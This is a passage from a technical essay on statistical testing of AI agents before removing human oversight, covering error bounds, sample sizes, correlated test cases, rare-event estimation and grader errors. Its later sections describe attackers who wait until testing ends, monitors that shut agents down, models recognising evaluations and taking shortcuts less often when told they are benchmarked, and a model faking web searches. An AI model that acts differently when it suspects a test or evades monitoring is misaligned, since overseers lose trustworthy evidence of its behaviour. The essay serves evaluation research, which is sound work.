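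| Like 1 error in 300 earlier claims: Beta(1, 299) | 0.43% | 0.90% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| Like 6 errors in 300 earlier claims: Beta(6, 294) | 1.14% | 1.87% | 40% | 96.9% |

All three analysts can be at least 95% sure that the agent meets the 2% standard. They disagree widely about the 1% standard, and only the second would approve the agent under it. If their beliefs come from tests of an earlier version, they are disagreeing about whether that version was similar enough for those tests to count.

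The first row almost matches the exact bound of 1.57% because the exact bound is what a Bayesian would get from Beta(1, 0), a slightly more pessimistic prior. Reading 95% confidence as a 95% chance is therefore nearly correct for someone who starts by considering all error rates equally likely. But before the test, that person gives the agent a 50% chance of being wrong on more than half of all claims, which nobody preparing to release it would believe.

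The prior matters even more when a test finds no errors. Winkler and colleagues take an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which an older contrast dye for medical scans causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different upper bounds. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), also gives 1.8%, but the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives 1.1%.

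Winkler and colleagues then choose a prior based on what doctors know about the old dye. The prior has an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old dye's, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

The beta distribution that fits Winkler and colleagues' two statements, Beta(0.042, 27.96), gives about a two-thirds chance that the new dye's risk is below one in a million, before any patient has received it. Neither statement implies this, and the prior looks modest because it carries the weight of only 28 patients. Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should be candid and use everything they know, which is good advice if analysts also check what else their prior implies. An AI developer could choose an equally favourable prior without noticing,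 and a regulator who saw only its average would not notice either.

### Why normal-approximation error bars fail

Many AI evaluations report simpler error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for evaluations with many questions. They rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. For an observed error rate r in n cases, the standard error and the 95% interval are:

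SE = √(r(1 − r)/n)

r ± 1.96 × SE

For two errors in 400, the 95% normal-approximation interval for the error rate runs from −0.19% to 1.19%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is too low. The one-sided version, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645, gives an upper bound of 1.08%, compared with the exact 1.57%.

This difference can lead to the wrong release decision. If the tolerated error rate is 1.2%, a tester who uses the normal approximation would pass an agent that makes two errors. But an agent with a true error rate of exactly 1.2% makes two or fewer errors in 14% of tests, so the false acceptance rate is almost three times the intended 5%.

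When a test finds no errors, the usual approximations give a standard error of zero, and so an upper bound of zero on the error rate. Five claims without a mistake would appear to prove that the agent never errs, although the exact upper bound is 45%. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned medical researchers that the approximations cannot be applied in this case. The problem persists in Wiesbrock's formula for the number of cases needed to test AI systems such as obstacle detectors for trains. The formula multiplies by the observed failure rate, so if a pilot test finds no failures, the required sample is zero.

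The approximation fails for two reasons. A bell curve is symmetrical, but when errors are rare the distribution of error counts is lopsided, because a count can be well above average but can't fall below zero. The standard error also depends on the observed rate, so an agent that makes few errors by luck gets both a low estimated error rate and a narrow error bar. The exact method avoids this by calculating how much the count would vary if the true rate were as high as the standard being tested.

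In a simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, generated 200 sets of test results for each, and counted how often the confidence intervals contained the true value. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all levels of accuracy, and the shortfall is much larger at the low error rates that matter here. A system with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of making no errors in 100 cases. When that happens, the normal approximation gives an upper bound of zero, so its supposed 95% bound covers the true rate only 63% of the time.

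A larger sample doesn't make the normal approximation more accurate if errors remain rare. With two errors in 10,000 cases, the approximation gives an upper bound of 0.043% and the exact method gives 0.063%, so the approximation is about 31% too low, as it was with two errors in 400. With 100 errors in 2,000 cases, the bounds are 5.80% and 5.88%, so the choice of method hardly matters. Most of Miller's examples resemble this last case, with thousands of questions and hundreds of wrong answers. The title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper warns against the approximation for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", though they decline to name a fixed cut-off. For a system that rarely fails, the number of errors is a better guide to the approximation's accuracy than the number of cases.

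Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper and Pearson's interval too wide. They prefer Bayesian intervals or Edwin Wilson's 1927 method, which keeps the bell curve but calculates its spread from the hypothesised rate. Their main simulation favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. In their simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the normal approximation.

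Wilson's method gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.50% for two errors in 400 claims, slightly tighter than the exact bound of 1.57%. It is a good choice for reporting a benchmark score, but its bound can fall below the true error rate more than 5% of the time. For example, an agent with a true error rate of 0.7% has a 6% chance of making no errors in 400 claims, and Wilson's bound would then be 0.67%. For a decision to remove human override, the exact bound is the better choice because it keeps this risk at or below 5%, and here it is only 0.07 percentage points higher.

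## How many test cases stricter standards need

The claims agent that made two errors in 400 claims failed the 1% standard, but it would have passed with two errors in 628. Stricter standards require much larger tests. Even with no errors, an agent must be tested on at least 2,995 claims to meet a 0.1% standard at 95% confidence.

### Tests with no errors

After n independent cases with no errors, the upper bound U satisfies (1 − U)ⁿ = α, where α is 0.05 at 95% confidence. Setting U to the tolerated rate p and solving for n gives:

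n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For a 1% standard, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.07, which rounds up to 299.

| Tolerated error rate | Cases at 95% confidence | Cases at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Lowering the tolerated rate tenfold makes the test about ten times as large, while moving from 95% to 99% confidence makes it only about 50% larger. If an expert takes ten minutes to check each decision, the 299 cases take about 50 hours and the 299,572 cases take about 50,000 hours, or roughly 28 years of full-time work.

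A test that includes several variants of the same case (a family) needs even more cases, because results within a family are correlated. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variants in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten variants per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 0.1% standard requires about 5,700 cases instead of 2,995. With 25 variants per family, the divisor is 3.4. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a model in which the error rate varies between families for a formal bound.

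Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur points out that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses on four of 328 prompts, although the testers had sampled five responses to each. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to users.

### Allowing some errors

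An agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what the 1% standard allows, passes the 299-case test only 74% of the time. Allowing some errors on the test makes such an agent more likely to pass, but each allowed error requires more cases to keep the false acceptance rate at or below 5%.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed for the 1% standard | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
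|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |
| 12 | 1,941 | Over 99.9% | 82% |

The right plan depends on the error rate the developer expects from the agent. If the expected rate is 0.1%, a test of 473 cases with one error allowed is worth the extra testing, since the 174 additional cases cut the chance of wrongly failing the agent from 26% to 8%. If the expected rate is 0.5%, the developer needs the plan in the last row, the smallest that passes such an agent at least 80% of the time. A plan with 1,818 cases and 11 errors allowed falls just short of that target.

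*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how to search for such a plan. The tester increases the number of cases one at a time. At each size, they find the most lenient pass mark that keeps false acceptance within its limit, then check whether a good system would pass often enough. The search ends at the first size that meets both targets.

The plan still allows up to 12 errors at stricter standards, because it depends mainly on the expected number of errors. An agent with a 0.05% error rate needs about 19,400 test cases to have the same 82% chance of showing that it meets a 0.1% standard.

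The tester also has to choose the plan before seeing results. Suppose a tester starts with 299 cases and, each time the agent fails, extends the test to the next row of the table, stopping at 773 cases. An agent with a 1% error rate would then pass about 11% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential tests use stricter pass marks to allow for checking the results repeatedly.

### From one action to a month's work

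A low error rate per action can still mean frequent errors over a month. If an agent takes N independent actions, each with error rate p, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Error rate per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

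An agent that settles 1,000 claims a month with a 0.1% error rate makes one error a month on average, and has a 63% chance of making at least one in any given month. The average number of errors and the chance of at least one are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. A footnote treats the chance of a harmful answer that day as equal to the expected number, which is one. The chance is 63%, because some days have two or more harmful answers and others have none. The two figures are close only when both are small.

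An organisation can also start from the monthly risk it will accept and calculate how many test cases it needs. Suppose an insurer will accept a 5% chance of a serious error in a month of 1,000 claims. The error rate per claim can then be at most about 0.005%, and showing this at 95% confidence takes about 58,400 claims without a serious error, or a little over 58 months' work. The number of months is the same for any workload, because a busier agent needs a lower error rate per claim but also handles more claims each month.

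If errors come in clusters, for example when a storm produces hundreds of similar claims, fewer months will contain an error, but the bad months will contain many. The risk can also differ between actions, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate the total risk by multiplying each query's chance of going well and subtracting the result from 1. They find that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the harmful output.

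### What a clean safety test is worth

Kaur also converts the evidence ratio into sample sizes. The table shows how many prompts a model must answer without a harmful output to cut the odds that it is unsafe by a given factor, when the acceptable rate of harmful outputs is half the unsafe rate.

| Reduction in the odds | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% | Unsafe rate 0.001% |
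|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The sample sizes for 95% confidence fall between the first two rows. How large a reduction a developer needs depends on how bad a wrong release would be compared with a delay. Kaur assumes that a laboratory can run at most 100,000 independent trials, in which case a test with no harmful outputs cannot even halve the odds that a model has a 0.001% harm rate, and the case for releasing it has to rest on other evidence. Tests too small for any row still give an upper bound on the harm rate, and Kaur wants laboratories to publish that bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs.

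The number of prompts needed depends heavily on setting the acceptable rate at half the unsafe rate. If the unsafe rate is 1%, a tenfold cut in the odds that a model is unsafe takes 458 clean prompts when the acceptable rate is 0.5%, but 255 when it is 0.1%, because the two kinds of model are then easier to tell apart.

Kaur also compares a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test, with a run that contains one harmful output. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, the clean run barely lowers the odds that the model is unsafe, while the run with one harmful output raises them by 54%. If the unsafe rate is 1%, Kaur calculates that the clean run is the stronger evidence. But at that rate both runs lower the odds that the model is unsafe, the clean run by a factor of about 14 and the other by a factor of nearly seven, because an unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520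 prompts.

To check the size of eight public test suites, Kaur then calculated how often each would detect a drop in harmful output from 1% of prompts with one model to 0.5% with a newer one. XSTest, which has 250 prompts, would detect it 14.9% of the time, the lowest rate. AdvBench would detect it 22.6% of the time, and a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench had the highest rate, 59.3%. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. This is nearly twice the 1,941 cases needed to test one agent against a fixed standard, because here both rates are uncertain.

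Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% harm rate after a run with no harmful outputs, but none has enough to rule out a 0.1% rate. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would complete AdvBench without a harmful output 59% of the time, and would do the same on StrongREJECT, another suite with 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

The audit's calculation uses only the number of prompts in each suite. XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice knowledge test, so these two suites don't measure harmful output.

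Tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones need fewer trials. Kaur imagines an expert campaign of attacks that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. The same drop would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a 0.1% harm rate. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert tries, because each attempt builds on the last. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower the odds by only a third.

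To use this argument, a laboratory has to measure how often the campaign succeeds against models it knows to be unsafe and how often it succeeds against acceptable ones. Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the rate for unsafe models. A failed campaign also gives evidence about whether an attacker can force the harm, rather than how often the harm happens in ordinary use.

### Making rare failures more common

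Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by testing an altered version of the system that fails more often and scaling the results down. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered version gives it once in ten. Each harmful answer from the altered version counts as a thousandth of a failure. If 500 samples contain 50 such answers, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers at all.

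Angell and colleagues altered models by adding a vector to their internal activations that made harmful answers more likely. Their estimates generally matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their experiments also show that testing only one answer per question can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they sampled one answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

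The method reduces the number of samples needed per question, but not the number of different questions a tester needs, because small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the question was reworded to ask how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%. An insurer mostly needs to know which claims its agent gets wrong, and sampling one claim thousands of times would not show this.

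Importance sampling also needs a reliable way to recognise a failure and access to the model's weights, which most customers of commercial AI companies don't have. Above all, the altered version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it rarely produces one kind of failure, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage, most runs miss that failure and give an estimate that is too low. A run that happens to include it gives that sample a very large weight, which makes the estimate unstable.

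*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this size in practice. Liu and colleagues tried Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples for each kind of harmful request. The method's estimates were 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods. The reference figure for illegal goods comes from only about 25 harmful answers, but chance variation in that figure can't explain most of the gap. In another experiment, they widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling and reused the old samples, which gave an estimate 58% too low.

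Their own method, weighted ensemble sampling, uses only the original model. It starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies answers that seem to be heading for a failure and drops some of the others, adjusting the answers' weights so that the total probability stays the same. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the related idea of breaking a rare event into a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened.

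Weighted ensemble estimates are correct on average, and testers can reuse the samples if they later change the definition of a failure. But in the main test, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. That test also cannot rank the methods precisely, because its reference figure comes from about 13 toxic stories in more than a million.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

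Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast failures among many more queries. They estimate each query's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, then measure how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest query in 10,000 would have about a 0.2% chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, the researchers fit this trend to the ten highest values in the test.

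Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of the riskiest misuse query, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low.

Forecasting is useful for finding dangers that a small test would miss, but it cannot replace a test at 95% confidence. The forecasts are too low a third of the time, far above the 5% limit on false acceptance, and Jones and colleagues do not provide a margin that would correct for this. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same mix of queries as the test contains and that the trend continues beyond the tested range. Attackers who adapt to the model would violate the first assumption.

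### Letting an AI label some of the cases

Expert labels are often the most expensive part of a test, so a tester might use a cheaper AI checker for some of them. Ham and colleagues propose SCALE, a procedure for choosing whether each case is labeled by the AI checker, a person, or the AI checker and then a person. It keeps a running total of the evidence that the error rate is high rather than low. People check the AI checker's labels where a human answer is likely to add the most evidence for its cost, and the test ends when the evidence is strong enough.

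In simulations, SCALE had to distinguish a 10% rate from a 20% rate, with at most a 1% chance of mistaking either one for the other. The AI checker was right 80% of the time. Collecting a case cost one unit, and asking the AI about it cost another.

| Cost of a human label | Saving compared with the cheaper of people alone and AI alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 5 | 19.7% |
| 10 | 36.4% |
| 20 | 21.0% |
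| 50 | None |

SCALE uses mostly human labels when they are cheap and almost only AI labels when human labels are very expensive, so the savings come between these extremes. The savings reached 39.2% when Ham and colleagues cut the permitted chance of each mistake to 0.01%. SCALE needs fewer human labels than a test in which people label everything, but it needs at least as many cases.

These savings probably won't carry over to the low error rates that matter for removing human override. Consider 1,000 decisions from an agent with a 1% error rate. An AI checker that is right 80% of the time flags eight of the ten errors, but it also flags 198 of the 990 correct decisions. If the agent's error rate were 0.5%, the share of decisions flagged would fall only from 20.6% to 20.3%. Detecting that difference using only the AI checker, at 95% confidence and with 80% power, would take about 112,000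 cases, compared with 1,941 if people labelled them. The tester would also need to know the checker's accuracy almost exactly, since an error of 0.3 percentage points in its false-alarm rate would hide the whole difference.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that corrected AI labels have the greatest advantage over human labels when the rate being measured is near 50%.

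If the tester doesn't know how accurate the checker is, Ham and colleagues have people and the AI label the same pilot cases until there are enough correct cases and enough errors. With a 1% error rate, collecting 100 errors takes about 10,000 human labels, five times as many as the 1,941-case test needs in total. The tester could skip this step if the checker already had a long record on the same kind of work.

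### Harm that takes several steps

Some harms happen only if an agent completes a series of steps, such as setting up its own server and then copying itself there. Testers can start the agent at each step and see whether it succeeds. A clean result means the agent failed every time. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate how many attempts a clean result covers once the agent is in use.

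The number of test cases a stricter standard needs depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four steps, the agent has a 1% chance of succeeding each time it attempts a step, and it makes 100 attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, and its chance is about 1.8%.

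Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four steps. They ask how many attempts a model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. In the worst case consistent with those failures, a model succeeds at each step roughly 8.8% of the time, so its probability of succeeding at all four in a row is about 1 in 16,600.

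If failures send the model back to the start, 169 attempts contain 166 places where a run of four could begin, and 166 / 16,600 is about 1%. A more exact computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, the same 40 failed runs cover only ten attempts.

The gap widens with longer use. Keeping the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-step task takes about 1,200 failed test runs if every failure resets the agent, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. Developers can therefore make an agent much easier to certify by clearing its files and saved logins after each failure, provided this erases its progress.

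The calculation holds only if the agent's chance of success at each step is no higher in use than in the test, whatever happened in earlier steps or attempts. An agent that learns from its failures breaks this condition, as does one whose attempts all succeed or fail for the same hidden reason. The agent must also have no other route to the goal. Clean runs from prepared starting points cannot show that these conditions hold. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which step-by-step tests underestimated how often agents completed the whole task.

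## When test results do not carry over to use

A claims agent that gets 2,995 test claims right in a row meets a 0.1% standard if the assumptions of the binomial test hold. The test claims must be independent and come from the same mix as the real work, the answer key must be right, and the agent must behave in use as it did in the test. Real tests usually violate at least one of these assumptions, and some violations are much easier to fix than others.

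### Test cases that fail together

Suppose Allianz writes 120 families of test claims with 25 variants in each, or 3,000 claims in all. Kaur's divisor for related cases, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is called the design effect. For families of m cases, it is the factor by which the correlation ρ within families multiplies the variance of the measured error rate. The 1 is the variance a case contributes by itself, and (m − 1)ρ comes from its correlation with the other m − 1 cases in its family. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 3,000 claims give about as much information as 880 independent ones.

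Adding more variants to each family soon adds little. A family of 25 counts as about 7.4 independent claims, and at this correlation no family can count as more than ten, however many variants it has. Doubling the variants to 50 per family raises the total from about 880 independent claims to 1,020, while doubling the number of families raises it to about 1,760. Experts have to label 6,000 claims either way, but new families take more work to write.

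Kaur warns against putting the 880 into the exact binomial formula, because the design effect corrects a variance and does not count real trials. The recommended alternative, the beta-binomial model, assumes that the families' error rates follow a beta distribution. If the agent gets all 3,000 claims right, the upper bound depends heavily on the method:

| How the tester treats 3,000 claims with no errors | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
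|---|---|
| 3,000 independent claims | 0.10% |
| Beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.1 | 0.20% |
| 880 independent claims (design effect) | 0.34% |
| 120 families, each counted as one trial | 2.47% |

The correction in the last row doesn't need a value for ρ, because a family fails if any of its claims fails, so the error rate per claim cannot be higher than the share of families that fail. The other corrections need an estimate of ρ, which a test with no errors cannot provide. The tester has to take the estimate from earlier tests that did produce errors, or test more families.

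In the Claude 2 test, the five responses to each prompt form a family. Four prompts, or 1.2% of all prompts, produced a harmful response, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced at least one, there were between four and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses.

The share of prompts with at least one harmful response shows how often a user who asks five times would get one, while the share of all responses that are harmful shows how often a user who asks once would. If the tolerated rate is 1%, the first share could be over the limit and the second well under it in the same test. Kaur notes that about half the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, so responses to the same prompt were clearly correlated. Anthropic could easily have settled the matter by publishing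 the number of harmful responses to each prompt.

### Conditions missing from the test

A test with no errors limits the error rate only for the mix of cases being tested. Suppose an agent always mishandles claims with handwritten receipts, which make up 0.1% of the claims the test is drawn from but 30% of the claims in use. A test of 299 claims has a 74% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, the agent would pass a 1% standard but get 30% of its real claims wrong. Kaur argues more generally that the cases an agent mishandles can be arbitrarily rare in testing and arbitrarily common in use, so the test result alone places no limit on the error rate in use.

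Applying a test result to real use requires a linking assumption, which limits how far the mix of cases in use can differ from the mix in the test. Allianz might assume that no kind of claim is more than three times as common in use as in the test. The error rate in use is then at most three times the rate in the test. To meet a 1% standard, the agent has to show a test error rate below a third of 1%, which takes 898 claims without an error instead of 299. A test of that size is practical, but Allianz would also need data on its real claims to justify the factor of three.

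To see how closely public tests resemble real use, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chats. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, using word frequencies and a neural network's representation of each sentence. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the real queries.

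This shows that the two benchmarks do not represent ordinary chats, which their designers never meant them to do. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check them against. On two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. We also can't tell from differences in wording how much the error rates differ.

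Wiesbrock proposes drawing test cases from an explicit probability model of the operating conditions. For an obstacle detector on a train, the tester lists conditions such as track, signals and weather, and divides each into classes. The tester then states how common each class is and how the classes depend on each other (skiers are unlikely in hot, dry regions). Software calculates the probability of every combination and samples test cases at those frequencies. In the pet classifier example, three in seven animals are dogs. If a third of dogs are black, one test image in seven should show a black dog. Combinatorial testing, a common software method that covers each combination about equally often, would get this proportion wrong.

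The tester can also use such a model to correct an existing test, for example by weighting the classifier's results on 900 cats and 100 dogs to match the real mix. But because the 100 dog images then represent 43% of all animals, the 1,000 images give only about as precise an estimate as 335 images in the real mix would.

The model's classes should be so fine that the system is equally likely to fail on any case within a class, but Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly achieve this systematically with realistic resources. He argues that a rough model is still better than none. That is fair for estimating an average error rate, but an upper bound calculated from a rough model does not increase to account for the model's mistakes.

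An organisation with an existing service can replay real work instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared them with the rates after release. Where a rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's tests based on difficult prompts.

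Replay was less reliable for predicting the rates themselves. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, which suggests roughly how much margin a linking assumption needs when only the users' requests change. Across all 20 categories, replay did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model.

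Replay also needs private data. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Replay still requires large samples, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones.

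### Errors that the grader misses

The binomial test also assumes that every decision is graded correctly, but in many AI tests the grader is another model. Suppose the grader misses 20% of errors and never flags a correct decision. If it flags two errors in 400 claims, the exact upper bound on the rate of flagged errors is 1.57%, so the bound on the true error rate is 1.57% / 0.8, or 1.96%. The agent still meets a 2% standard, but it would fail if the grader missed 22% of errors. With a grader that misses 20%, an agent with no flagged errors needs 373 claims to meet a 1% standard, instead of 299.

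The tester also has to estimate the miss rate. Suppose the grader misses 20 of 100 known errors. To keep the overall confidence level at 95%, the tester can calculate the upper bounds on the rate of flagged errors and the miss rate at 97.5% each. These bounds are 1.79% and 29.2%, so the bound on the true error rate is 1.79% / (1 − 0.292), or about 2.5%. The agent now fails the 2% standard, although its performance has not changed.

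Known errors may also be easier to catch than unknown ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a monitor to detect when models cheat in its tests, and estimated the monitor's miss rate from examples that people found by hand. If people and the monitor miss the same subtle cheating, that estimate will be too low. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

False alarms, by contrast, make an agent look worse than it is. A grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of correct decisions adds about two errors to a test of 400 claims, enough to make an agent with two real errors fail the 2% standard. Experts can easily correct this by rechecking the few flagged claims. Missed errors take much more work to find because they are scattered among the claims that the grader passed. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of those are wrong, experts would have to check 1,497 of them and find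 no errors. Planting known errors, as Hsu and colleagues suggest for human reviewers, takes far fewer checks but works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

A stricter grader can also change what the test measures. Kaur points out that the same model has a higher harm rate under a judge that flags borderline outputs. An organisation therefore has to settle the grading rule when it sets the tolerated error rate, because a 1% limit means little without that rule.

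### Attackers who wait until the test is over

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who can interfere with an agent but waits until the agent has passed its test. The test results are exactly what they would be without an attacker, so no analysis of them can reveal one. Singh compares this to the defeat devices that let cars meet emission limits in tests while exceeding them on the road.

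Suppose the agent handles H unchecked tasks after passing. Let v be its failure rate under attack, p its failure rate otherwise, and g the probability that it passes when nobody interferes during the test. The attacker can then cause an average of

H × (v − p) × g

extra failures. For 1,000 tasks, a 50% failure rate under attack, a 1% rate otherwise and a 95% chance of passing, this is about 466. The test affects only g, so making it stricter reduces the damage only by failing more good agents. The test has still done its job, because it limited the error rate during testing. The mistake is to apply that limit to a period when the attacker behaves differently.

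Singh tried this with a simulated banking assistant, which passed the test in all 48 runs. After each run, the assistant received the same four tasks twice, once with an attack and once without. It broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without one. The assistant used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. A newer model might resist the attack more often, but the test would still not detect any attack that works on it, because the test included no attacks.

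Hiding when testing ends gives limited protection. In another experiment, an AI attacker received only noisy hints about whether testing was over. Its average estimate of the probability that testing had ended was 7% during the test and 74% afterwards.

When test results do not carry over to use, the available remedy is to keep monitoring the agent and shut it down permanently if failures accumulate. Singh tested such a monitor against an attacker who could see its rule and running score. The monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks and raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack. But it shut down the agent in 45 of the 48 attacked runs, and the average number of tasks the agent carried out fell from 24 to 12.21. Violations per task carried out therefore fell proportionally less than total violations, from 0.50 to about 0.31. The monitor also needs a reliable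 record of each failure, and it cannot undo harm that happens before the shutdown. Where an organisation can cut off an attacker's access to the agent's inputs, that may be the better use of its money.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can produce the same kind of gap without an outside attacker if it recognises tests and behaves differently in them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

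That figure doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested, or that it acted differently as a result. But if suspicion changes its behaviour, nearly all of the test measured how the model behaves when suspicious, and a larger test of the same kind would only measure that more precisely.

Models can tell many tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. Williams and colleagues found an even larger difference with GPT-5.2, which classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

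Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment on one task, which tempted models to take a shortcut. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Knecht et al., 2026) found that reasoning models which state that they are in a test behave much the same anyway.

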